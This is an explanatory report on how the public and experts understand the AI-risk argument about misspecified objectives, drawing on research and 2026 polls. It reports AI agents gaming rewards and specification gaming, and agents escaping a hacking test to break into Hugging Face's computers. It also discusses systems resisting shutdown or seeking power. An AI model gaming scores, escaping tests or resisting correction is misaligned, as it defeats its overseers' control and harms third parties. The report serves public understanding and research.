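# What the public and elites understand about AI risk: objectives, specification and optimisation

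## What does the argument about AI objectives say, and what counts as understanding it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things such as recognising images, writing text or planning routes. Its developers rarely write out each action in advance. They set an objective, which is the quantity or outcome they build or train the system to achieve, and the system finds the actions. One argument for AI risk is that if the objective leaves out something people care about, a capable system can do great harm by achieving exactly that objective, even if nobody intends harm and nothing malfunctions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for policymakers, traces concern about losing control of machines to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who worked in the early decades of computing.

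Researchers, legislators, officials and their staff now make decisions that depend on whether the argument is right. They are "elites" in the sense that they have expert or political influence over AI. Pollsters often ask the public how worried it is about AI, but seldom check whether respondents, worried or not, could explain the argument. A respondent's level of worry is hard to interpret without knowing what they have in mind.

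### The argument in steps

Specification is the act of stating an objective, or the statement itself, in the form of a rule, a score, a reward or an instruction. Optimisation is a search for the option that scores best on the objective. Misspecification is a gap between the stated objective and what its writers wanted. Misalignment is the broader term for a system pursuing goals that conflict with what people want, whether because of misspecification or because of what the system learned in training. An instrumental subgoal is something useful for almost any objective, such as staying switched on or gaining resources.

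With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers give a system an objective, or the system learns one in training.
2. The objective omits something that matters to people.
3. Stronger optimisation finds options that score well on the objective and sacrifice what it omits.
4. A capable system gains from instrumental subgoals, whatever its objective is.
5. Correction then becomes hard, because a system that people switch off or alter will no longer achieve its objective.

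Other versions break the argument into different claims. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises, including that powerful planning systems will be feasible by 2070 and that people will have strong incentives to build them. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, uses four claims: some systems will be capable enough to pose the risk, some of those will have misaligned goals, some misaligned systems will seek power, and the outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Surveys have presented AI researchers with a shorter version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the research group AI Impacts keeps a list of arguments that researchers have tested on the public.

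A person can accept all five steps above and still think the resulting harm would be limited.

The technical literature also has several names for the early steps of the argument. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that an imperfect measure breaks down once somebody optimises hard for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the law as the root of a family of terms that includes reward gaming, reward overoptimisation and specification gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, uses "specification gaming" for any case in which a system meets the letter of its objective but misses the intended outcome, and reserves "reward hacking" for exploits of the reward or the measuring mechanism itself. People can follow the argument without knowing these terms, so a quiz on them would not test understanding.

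### An invented example: the delivery planner

In this invented example, a delivery firm uses a planning program whose objective is to minimise average delivery time in minutes. The program selects whichever of three possible schedules has the lowest average.

| Schedule | Delivery time | Driver shift | Score: minutes only | Score: plus 1 per hour above 8 | Score: plus 2 per hour above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
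| A | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 27 minutes | 10 hours | 27 | 29 | 31 |
| C | 24 minutes | 14 hours | 24 | 30 | 36 |

At first the program can search only A and B. It picks B, which saves three minutes but makes each driver work two extra hours. Then the firm installs a better version that can also find C, and it picks C. Deliveries are even faster, and drivers now work 14 hours.

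The objective was the same in both versions and left out drivers' hours. This omission did little harm when the search was narrow but much more when it was wider. People commonly expect a better planner to give better results, which is a sound expectation only if the objective covers everything the firm cares about.

An obvious fix is to include the hours in the score. With a penalty of 1 for each hour above 8, the scores for A, B and C are 30, 29 and 30, so the program picks B and the drivers still work two hours too long. With a penalty of 2, the scores are 30, 31 and 36, and it picks A. The program switches from C to B when the penalty passes 0.75, and from B to A when it passes 1.5. The penalty sets the trade-off between overwork and delivery time. At 1, an hour of overwork counts the same as one minute of delivery time. If the firm regards eight hours as a proper limit, that penalty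 is wrong, even though the objective now includes the hours.

The penalty of 2 gave the right answer for three schedules, but it can give the wrong one when a fourth is added. A schedule with 20-minute deliveries and 12-hour shifts would score 20 plus 8, or 28, which beats A. A firm that means eight hours as a limit would do better to exclude longer shifts altogether, although a rule of that kind protects only what the firm thought to mention.

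The example covers only the first three steps. A manager who sees the rota can overrule it, and the program doesn't make that difficult. Carlsmith describes a similar case, in which a system that runs an electrical grid sends power only to town A during certain storms, although its designers meant it to supply town B as well. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system does nothing to keep or extend its control of the grid, so Carlsmith considers it far less dangerous than one that does.

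### Which steps people dispute

The least disputed part of the argument concerns what happens when a system optimises an objective that omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this formally in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the system's objective includes only some of them, and all the attributes draw on limited resources. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could give up a little of it to get more of an included attribute and score higher.

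Their example is a recommender system for online content with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is therefore highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the system maximises only revenue plus engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and utility drops to about 14.1.

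A loss of this kind need not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that people end up arbitrarily badly off requires further conditions, chiefly that the omitted attributes can fall very low and that increases in the other attributes cannot compensate indefinitely. They also show that a person who can update the objective at regular intervals does gain, at least in theory. The argument therefore depends largely on the claim that correction becomes hard.

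Practical evidence also supports the point about omission. Hadshar already judged the evidence for specification gaming strong in 2023. One of her cases is a health-care screening system that used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because unequal access to care meant lower spending on Black patients, the system rated them as less sick than they were. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan (2026) turned a set of classic safety tests into text tasks with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Language models did well on the reward but poorly on the hidden objective, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) widened the gap.

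It is less clear whether stronger systems exploit such gaps more often. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, cites one comparison in which a model exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a related model with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this result suggestive for one family of models and does not infer a general effect of scale.

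A common objection is that the argument assumes a machine capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that blind rule-following would derail it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down public statements on AI risk into premises, reconstructs this objection from the investor Marc Andreessen. Thorstad gives a more careful version in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Russell imagines a system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible, which gives every living person tumours in order to run trials. Thorstad gave that goal to GPT-4o, by his own account far from the best model, and its response rejected the plan for sensible moral reasons.

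Carlsmith had already answered this argument. He expects capable systems to understand what people mean, and thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue it. If its score counted only minutes, the delivery planner would pick C even if it contained a perfect description of labour law. Thorstad's exchange is evidence of how a model answers a question about a goal. Çağatan's tasks are more relevant because the models in them acted under a score, though the tasks are small and artificial.

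Some researchers doubt that AI systems pursue any objective steadily enough for the argument to apply. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks at least 30 times each and separated consistent errors (the same wrong answer each time) from scattered ones. The scattered share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of a wrong goal, and they conclude that misspecification deserves relatively more attention. This weakens the later steps of the argument but not the early ones. The frontier models they tested date from 2025, so the result may not carry over to later ones.

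The step about instrumental subgoals divides philosophers most. Thorstad separates three claims that its defenders tend to conflate: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but points out that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An artificial agent might likewise have other goals that restrain it.

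Carlsmith interprets the human case differently. Few people think building a billion-dollar company is worth devoting their lives to, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, and a very capable system might be able to gain power with about as little effort. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between these two views. He uses formal decision theory and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He also proves that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without already having information about its goals, which limits how much the claim predicts. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

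Carlsmith contrasts correcting an AI system with cleaning up nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to remove but does not work against the people removing it, whereas a capable system with a reason to stay switched on might work against the people trying to correct it. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about this risk. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think that systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

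### Goals that a system learns for itself

Even if the objective is complete, a trained system may learn a different goal from the one it was trained on. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The reward was correct, but during training, getting the coin and going to that spot earned the same score. Specialists call this failure goal misgeneralisation. In 2023, Hadshar found much thinner evidence for it than for misspecification. The known cases were demonstrations, and researchers could see only what the systems did, which does not prove that they had learned a goal at all. Understanding the argument includes recognising that writing the objective more carefully is an incomplete remedy.

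### Two other arguments that people confuse with it

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice or a government agency looks for dissidents. Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use as one category of risk and place loss of control in another, malfunctions. In the delivery example, a manager who uses the program to exhaust the drivers on purpose is misusing it. A manager who wishes them well but forgets to mention their hours gets the same 14-hour shifts. Keeping AI from people who intend harm helps only with the first manager. The categories can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control, but the argument about objectives does not depend on anyone doing so.

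People also confuse the argument with the story of a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers. None of the argument's five steps refers to consciousness, feeling or hatred. The delivery planner has no attitude towards drivers, and its score does not include their hours. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and state that these definitions assume nothing about whether AI systems are conscious. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target.

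This confusion can lead one person to dismiss the argument because computers cannot feel anger, and another to fear AI because computers might one day feel it. Neither is responding to the actual argument. Specialists freely use ordinary words such as "goal", "seek" and "try", which probably makes the mistake easier to make.

Incompetence is a third case. If a trading program loses money because its forecast of a share price was wrong, Carlsmith would not call it misaligned, since its objective was right.

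### Awareness, comprehension, acceptance and concern

A survey about this argument could measure any of four things, and its results would apply only to those it measured. The sample questions in the table are invented.

| What the survey measures | Meaning | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Having heard of the argument | "Before today, had you heard the claim that AI could do serious harm because its objective leaves something out?" |
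| Comprehension | Being able to restate the argument or apply it to a new case, as a test shows | "A hospital program sets appointment lengths so as to minimise waiting time. Which of these outcomes illustrates the argument?" |
| Acceptance | Judging the argument's claims to be true or likely | "How likely is it that a highly capable AI system would resist being switched off in order to achieve its objective?" |
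| Concern | How worried a person says they are, or how high a priority they give the risk | "How worried are you about AI systems that pursue the wrong objective?" |

The philosophers and researchers above show that a person can score high on one measure and low on another. Thorstad restates the argument in detail and rejects a central part of it, so he would score high on comprehension and low on acceptance. Tarsney defends one premise but is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised it to more than 10%. He could honestly answer no if asked whether such a catastrophe is likely, but he also called the chance disturbingly substantial, so he would presumably score high on a question about concern.

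Members of the public can combine awareness, understanding, acceptance and concern in different ways. Someone who has read many headlines about AI taking over has awareness, but perhaps nothing else. Someone who trusts a famous scientist may accept the conclusion without being able to explain any step of the argument. A third person may be very worried about AI because of forged videos or job losses, and would tick "very worried" in a poll on AI risk without thinking about objectives. A fourth may follow the argument and find it convincing, but worry more about the cost of housing.

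The question "Do you understand this argument?" measures confidence rather than comprehension. A respondent who believes the argument is about robots that resent humans will truthfully answer yes, because he understands the argument he has in mind. A careful respondent who could apply the argument correctly may answer "not really" because she is aware of how much she doesn't know about computing.

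A test of understanding needs answers that can be wrong. For the hospital question, the options might be that a hacker steals the patient records, that the program comes to resent the patients, that it crashes on a busy day, or that it makes appointments so short that doctors miss illnesses. Only the last is correct. The others correspond to misuse, hostility and breakdown, so a wrong answer also gives a clue to the respondent's mental model, the picture of how a system works that a person uses to explain and predict its behaviour. One question is not enough, because a quarter of people who guess would get it right and because it covers only omission and optimisation. Subgoals and correction need their own questions. Asking respondents to restate the argument in their own words reveals more, provided they have not just read the phrases that researchers will look for.

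It is also better to measure acceptance of each step in the argument separately. A single question on whether AI threatens humanity cannot distinguish people who doubt that objectives leave things out from people who doubt that a system would resist correction, and the evidence on those two points is very different.

To find out whether an explanation changes any of this, researchers can use a pre-post design, in which they ask the same people the same question before and after they see the explanation. A control group sees unrelated or neutral material, which lets researchers separate the effect of the explanation from everything else that might change the answers. Answers can also change because participants guess what the researcher hopes to hear, which is called a demand effect. This is a serious problem for questions about acceptance and concern asked right after a persuasive video,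 because the hoped-for answer is usually obvious. A good comprehension question is less affected, because guessing what the researcher hopes to hear does not tell a participant which schedule the delivery planner picks.

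## How worried are people, and what reasons do they give?

Most Americans say they are worried about AI, and most see at least a moderate risk that it will one day destroy humanity. Pollsters have learned much less about why. In September and October 2026, they asked about the size of the risk, the speed of development and the conduct of AI companies. The answers measure concern, acceptance or priority, not comprehension. In a few smaller studies, people explained their views, mostly by citing jobs, privacy, more urgent problems or people misusing AI, and hardly any of the explanations were about what a system's objective leaves out.

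### The attack on Hugging Face

The polls followed a summer of news about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. In METR's view, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the program that scored their attempts worked.

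If METR is right, the incident resembles the delivery planner more than a revolt. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill inside a closed test, but the agents focused on the score and went outside the test to learn about it. The parallel is loose, since METR had to infer a motive from what the agents did and wrote, but it fits the incident far better than hatred of humans does.

Someone who followed the story in the news could easily have concluded instead that the agents had turned on their makers, that a criminal had directed them, or that OpenAI had been careless with ordinary software. None of the poll results below comes from a question about the cause. Such a question would have shown whether respondents understood a real event that many of them had heard of. Ipsos did ask about the news, but its question was about the industry's warnings, and 69% said they had followed reports that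 major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight.

### The polls of September and October 2026

The London firm Public First polled Americans for the news outlet Politico, and The Express Tribune reported the results in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) two days later, and Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) at the end of September. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The table shows these polls alongside the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

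| Poll | Respondents and date | Subject of the question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults, online, 13–15 September | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | Acceptance |
| CBS News | US adults, published 18 September | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will | Concern |
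| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 1,277 US adults, online, four days to 20 September | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not | Concern |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September | How concerned people are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all | Concern |
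| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | US adults, published 8 October | How important it is that the US government keeps AI under human control | About 8 in 10 say extremely or very | Priority |

Politico summarised its own poll as showing that 63% of Americans think AI could destroy humanity one day. The left-wing news site Common Dreams went further in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The 63% combines the 26% who called the risk moderate with the 37% who called it significant or almost certain. The question was also about risk, not fear, and many people consider driving moderately risky without being afraid of it.

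Quinnipiac's 73% also needs careful reading, because its question combines "could" with "potentially". Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can truthfully answer "somewhat concerned". The 38% who are "very concerned" are close in number to the 37% in Politico's two upper categories, but neither poll shows that the two groups contain the same kind of people.

A question about likelihood gave a much lower figure. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Part of the gap between 27% and 63% must be because a moderate risk need not be a likely one. People also state different probabilities depending on the format in which they give them.

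In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of the whole sample expected extinction but did not rank AI that high, and about 2% expected extinction and did. Those who left AI out may not care about the risk, or they may have ranked it below prices, health care and wages, which affect them every week. Someone who expects extinction in a hundred years, or who thinks no politician could prevent it, might leave AI off the list and still care a good deal.

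The AP-NORC question on human control is the closest in subject to the later steps of the argument, where AI systems become hard to correct. But it asks what the government should do, and a person can want human control without believing that any system would resist it. Respondents rated protecting workers about as important as human control. They might also have understood "human control" in different ways, such as a doctor checking a program's diagnosis, Congress supervising the industry, or engineers being able to switch a system off.

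Support for slowing down varies with the choices on offer. Ipsos found that 55% thought slower development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while about a third gave neither answer. In a Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is already "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% preferred to continue for the sake of the benefits. When Quinnipiac gave four options, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. Quinnipiac also found that 86% favoured independent safety standards even if they delay development. People may want such standards because of job losses, forged videos or electricity bills, so we cannot tell from their support which harm they hope to prevent. Supporting the standards also does not mean opposing AI itself. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed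 that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

### Who is worried

Democrats worry more than Republicans, by a margin that depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. AP-NORC found a wider gap on speed, with about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Questions about speed or about "AI risks" in general probably make people think of regulation, industry and the environment, on which the parties already disagree, whereas a question about the end of humanity is less partisan.

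Surveys differ on whether older or younger people are more concerned about AI. The AI Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group, found that concern rose from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' views of AI became more negative in 2026, especially among young adults, and that this included views of its effect on jobs. The word "concern" covers different fears, and a young worker may be worried about a career while an older voter is worried about human survival.

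Older people were also more worried in Russia. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,800 adults by the polling group Russian Field and the science site Naked Science, conducted between 3 and 6 November 2026. Respondents were asked whether fears that AI could slip out of human control were more justified or more exaggerated. Eighteen per cent answered "definitely justified" and 41% "rather justified", a total of 59%, although the newspaper gives it as more than 60%. Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated. Among people under 30, 49% found the fears justified, compared with 68% of those over 60. The question measures acceptance, and it is more specific than most of the American ones because it mentions loss of control, though it does not specify how control would be lost.

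Frequent AI users are only a little less worried about AI than other people. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found in August that half of Americans said they were worried, as did 48% of daily users. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, described in Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, found a larger difference on politics. Among people who use AI at least weekly, 46% feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never use it. This may be because using AI reassures people, or because worried people avoid it.

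### Whether worry has grown

The usual baseline is a US survey of 2,000 people by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in 2018–19. Each respondent rated several of fifteen global risks, and the full results are in GovAI's *Appendix B*. About 28% thought AI had a more than 60% chance of causing harm within ten years. About 61% thought the same of large cyber attacks, and the share was lower than AI's only for synthetic biology. AI ranked last on severity, with 35% expecting a severe or catastrophic impact.

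Zhang and Dafoe gave respondents a definition that covered "intended or unintended consequences" that cause widespread harm to people, the economy or the environment. This combined misuse and misspecification in one item, so the results cannot show which of the two people expected. None of the 2026 polls repeats the item, so there is no precise measure of the change since then. Still, it would be hard to conclude from the last-place ranking in 2018 and the 2026 results that nothing had changed.

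Polls from the last two years show changes in general attitudes to AI more clearly than changes in fear of losing control. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, well up on the previous April. When Quinnipiac asked the same question again in September, the figure was 53%. The share who think AI is having a negative effect on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September in Reuters/Ipsos polling, with a margin of error of 3 points. The largest change was in anger, with Rutgers finding that 19% of Americans were angry about AI in late 2024 and 30% in August 2026.

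Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share holding that view at 63% in February, months before the Hugging Face attack. AP-NORC found 64% in the autumn. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%. Without the unsure, Pew's figure would be 75%. It is therefore unclear from these two polls whether the summer's incidents changed anyone's mind, and the questions about human survival have no earlier wave with the same wording for comparison.

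### Harm by people or harm by machines

Quinnipiac also asked respondents whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33% chose agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% had no opinion.

The 73% who said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival overlap with the 52% who were more concerned about what people would do with it. Since the two figures add up to 125%, at least a quarter of all adults must have given both answers. For them, misuse is probably a large part of the threat. Anyone who cites the 73% as public support for the argument about objectives is counting these people too.

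Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI agents acting on their own. The poll supports a weaker claim, that more Americans put misuse first, because it made respondents choose between the two and didn't measure how much each one worried them. Someone who rates misuse at nine out of ten and autonomous agents at eight would give the same answer as someone who has never thought about agents. When CBS News asked about the two separately, most Americans said they worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more said they worry about people using the models to do harm. Misuse ranks first in both polls, but many people hold both worries.

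The choice also doesn't show how well a respondent understands the argument. A specialist who can state all five steps may choose misuse because criminals already have the tools, whereas dangerous loss of control may be years away. Someone else may choose agents because he has seen a film in which robots hate their makers. A careless reader of the poll would think the film-goer understands misalignment better, even though the specialist would do better on a comprehension test.

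The options also leave out cases like the delivery planner under a well-meaning manager. Nobody uses the planner to do harm, and a scheduling program is hardly an autonomous agent. A respondent with the worry the argument describes would have to choose between two answers, neither of which mentions an objective. A third option, such as "AI doing harm because its developers gave it the wrong goal", would have been more informative, although it would still have measured concern.

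### What respondents picture when they hear "AI"

Some respondents may not be thinking of agents or survival. In 2025, Ipsos found Americans almost evenly divided on whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks, 42% to 41%, while Pew found 50% more concerned than excited and only 10% more excited than concerned. To explore this difference for *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the research firm Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 US adults on 30 October 2025, and an AI interviewer then asked each of them what they had been picturing.

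Most respondents were thinking of tools such as ChatGPT. Others had in mind virtual assistants, search, fitness trackers or medical software, and some had a vague or futuristic idea unrelated to anything they used. The larger difference was between people who considered only their own lives and the 36% who also considered society. Of those who considered only their own lives, 62% said that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 10% disagreed, compared with 31% and 39% of those who also considered society.

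Among their concerns about society, people mentioned job losses most often, followed by privacy and surveillance. Several thought that large companies would keep the gains, and people repeatedly raised false information and election manipulation. Second Raven does not list loss of control over AI systems among the concerns. Some people may still have feared it, because the opening question was about products and services, which steered them towards thinking about their phones rather than the future of humanity.

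Second Raven's data do not establish its claim that what people had in mind "determined entirely" how they answered. The interviewer asked what they had in mind only after they had answered, so people who disliked AI may have looked for social harms to justify their answers. The firm also calls its overall result of 50% to 20% familiar, though Ipsos had found twice as many people who disagreed. But the interviews are good evidence that people take the same word in a poll to mean very different things.

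In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked people which technologies use AI. 64% chose social robots, 63% virtual assistants and 56% driverless vehicles, but only 36% chose Google Search and 28% the recommendations on Netflix or Amazon. Recommendation systems are among the clearest everyday examples of programs that optimise a score, yet many people who used one daily did not count it as AI and used the term only for machines that talk or move.

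In April 2026, the Chapman survey of 1,221 adults included questions on AI for the first time. The fear that AI will harm politics ranked third among all American fears, at 51.9%, behind corrupt officials and a world war. The fear that it will harm the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%. Both are real concerns about AI, and people can hold them without any view about its objectives.

Pollsters mostly ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI, which measures confidence. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 14% of adults felt they knew a great deal about AI and 31% a good amount, while 19% said hardly anything. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, instead asked questions that had right answers. Just under half of adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer could accurately assess its ability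 to act against being shut down. Adults with high scores were more likely than others to see the risks of advanced AI as good reasons not to develop it.

The item about shutdown is close to the argument's last two steps, but it tests only whether respondents know a fact. A person may know that AI systems have acted to avoid being switched off and still explain it by a will to live. The link between knowledge and caution is also open to doubt, because if the right answer is that AI can deceive and resist shutdown, a respondent who suspects AI of everything will score well without knowing anything.

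### Reasons for agreeing that AI could cause extinction

The best evidence on people's reasons comes from *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The statement, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), is that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities first surveyed Americans and found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and invited them to write briefly why. One respondent wrote that 39 years had passed since a 1984 paper, which dates the answers to 2023.

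The statement doesn't specify how AI would cause harm, so a person can agree with it because she expects terrorists to design a virus with AI, because she expects machines to become conscious, or because she has followed the argument about objectives. The 59% therefore measures how many people accept the risk and consider it a priority, but not how they think it would arise.

Rethink Priorities analysed the comments of people who disagreed and did not formally code the rest, even though more people agreed than disagreed. It explains that the comments of people who agreed seemed less informative because many simply repeated that AI was a risk, as in "It has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously". It proposes interviews or focus groups as a next step, since an interviewer can ask what the risk consists of and how it would come about.

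Reporters have asked a few individuals for their reasons. In the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, says his main concern is the loss of jobs, including his own. He also mentions the film *Terminator*, which he says people relate to, and says he can't control where AI is going. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, fears for children and for privacy. Kelly Opp of Albuquerque expects AI to make people lazy and weaken personal ties, though the speed of development doesn't bother her. These three people were chosen by reporters and aren't a representative sample, but they illustrate how someone can worry about AI without having a view on whether a system might pursue a badly chosen objective.

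Some people may be relying on the authority of those who give the warnings. About half of the respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can think these leaders are sincere and still not trust them with the technology. Neither pollster reports whether the people who believe the warnings are also the ones who expect disaster.

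### Reasons for rejecting the extinction statement

In the second survey, 342 people (about 31% of the sample) disagreed with the statement. Rethink Priorities sorted their comments into themes, and one comment could count under several. The last column of the table relates each theme to the five steps of the argument.

| Theme | Share of the 342 | Typical reason | Relation to the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
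| Other priorities | 36.0% | Nuclear war, pandemics or climate change matter more | Rejects no step |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI will not wipe out humanity, though it may do other harm | Rejects the size of the outcome |
| Not yet | 21.6% | Today's AI is too weak to be a threat | Doubts present capability and leaves the steps open for later systems |
| Under our control | 8.8% | People program AI and can regulate it or switch it off | Rejects step 5, and sometimes step 2 |
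| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do a great deal of good | Rejects no step |
| Not capable | 5.0% | AI is not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough | Doubts capability, or denies a consciousness that the argument does not assume |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films | Rejects no step |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body | Doubts that a system could gain power, as step 4 supposes |

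Many of the respondents who gave the most common reason thought it extreme to compare AI to nuclear war. This reason is not an objection to the argument itself, and Rethink Priorities points out that these respondents might still support action on AI. Some read the statement as claiming that the three dangers are equal, which its wording does not strictly require. The comparison seems to have annoyed younger people more, since 43.3% of those below the median age gave this reason, against 27.8% of the older half. That finding was exploratory, and Rethink Priorities calls for larger samples to confirm it.

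The reply that AI is not yet dangerous justifies doing nothing only if AI will stay weak for a long time or people will be able to respond quickly when it grows stronger. Few of the comments state either assumption. Some rest on experience, such as that of one respondent whose phone could not take dictation reliably, which was a fair observation about phones in 2023. Fewer people would probably give this kind of reply now, after a year in which agents broke into another company's computers, so the share for this theme may be the most out of date.

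The same goes for the theme of benefits. In another Rethink Priorities survey from the period, 48% of respondents leaned towards expecting more good than harm from AI, and 31% towards more harm. By September 2026, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good, although Quinnipiac asked only about their day-to-day lives.

Only the comments about control, capability and physical presence dispute how a system could do harm or escape correction. They make up at most 14.4% of the total, or about 49 people. Disagreement with the statement is therefore weak evidence that somebody has considered the argument and found a flaw in it, and equally weak evidence of ignorance. The comments were short, people often explain an attitude after the fact, and a respondent who wrote about climate change may have had other objections he did not mention. The sample came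 from an online panel and was not weighted to match the population, so the shares describe these 342 people better than they describe American sceptics in general.

Few respondents relied on the belief that only a conscious machine could be dangerous. The 5% in the "not capable" group were about 17 people, and some of them had intelligence or autonomy in mind rather than consciousness. One thought AI had no reason to take over because it feels no emotion, which is an objection to the idea of a resentful machine but not to the argument about objectives. Nobody coded the comments of people who agreed with the statement, so it is unknown how many agreed because they expect machines to develop feelings.

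The comments on control are the most useful for studying what people understand, because they contain several different beliefs. One person expected AI to be easy to program to behave responsibly, which contradicts the second step, that objectives leave things out. Another inferred from companies' filters for illegal or sexual content that the companies control everything their systems do. The filters are evidence of some control, but much less than this person inferred.

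Another respondent wrote that AI "will only do as programed". Rethink Priorities treats comments of this kind as possible misunderstandings. The remark is at least incomplete as a description of a system that learns from data. Even if it were entirely true, it would not rule out the first three steps, because the delivery planner also does only what it is programmed to do.

One more respondent admitted to not fully understanding AI and could not see why people would be unable to shut off the computer running a dangerous system. This is a reasonable and direct challenge to the fifth step. Whether an off switch seems sufficient depends on what a person imagines is running on that computer: a fixed list of instructions, a mind with wishes of its own, or a program that searches for whatever raises its score.

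## How do people think AI systems work?

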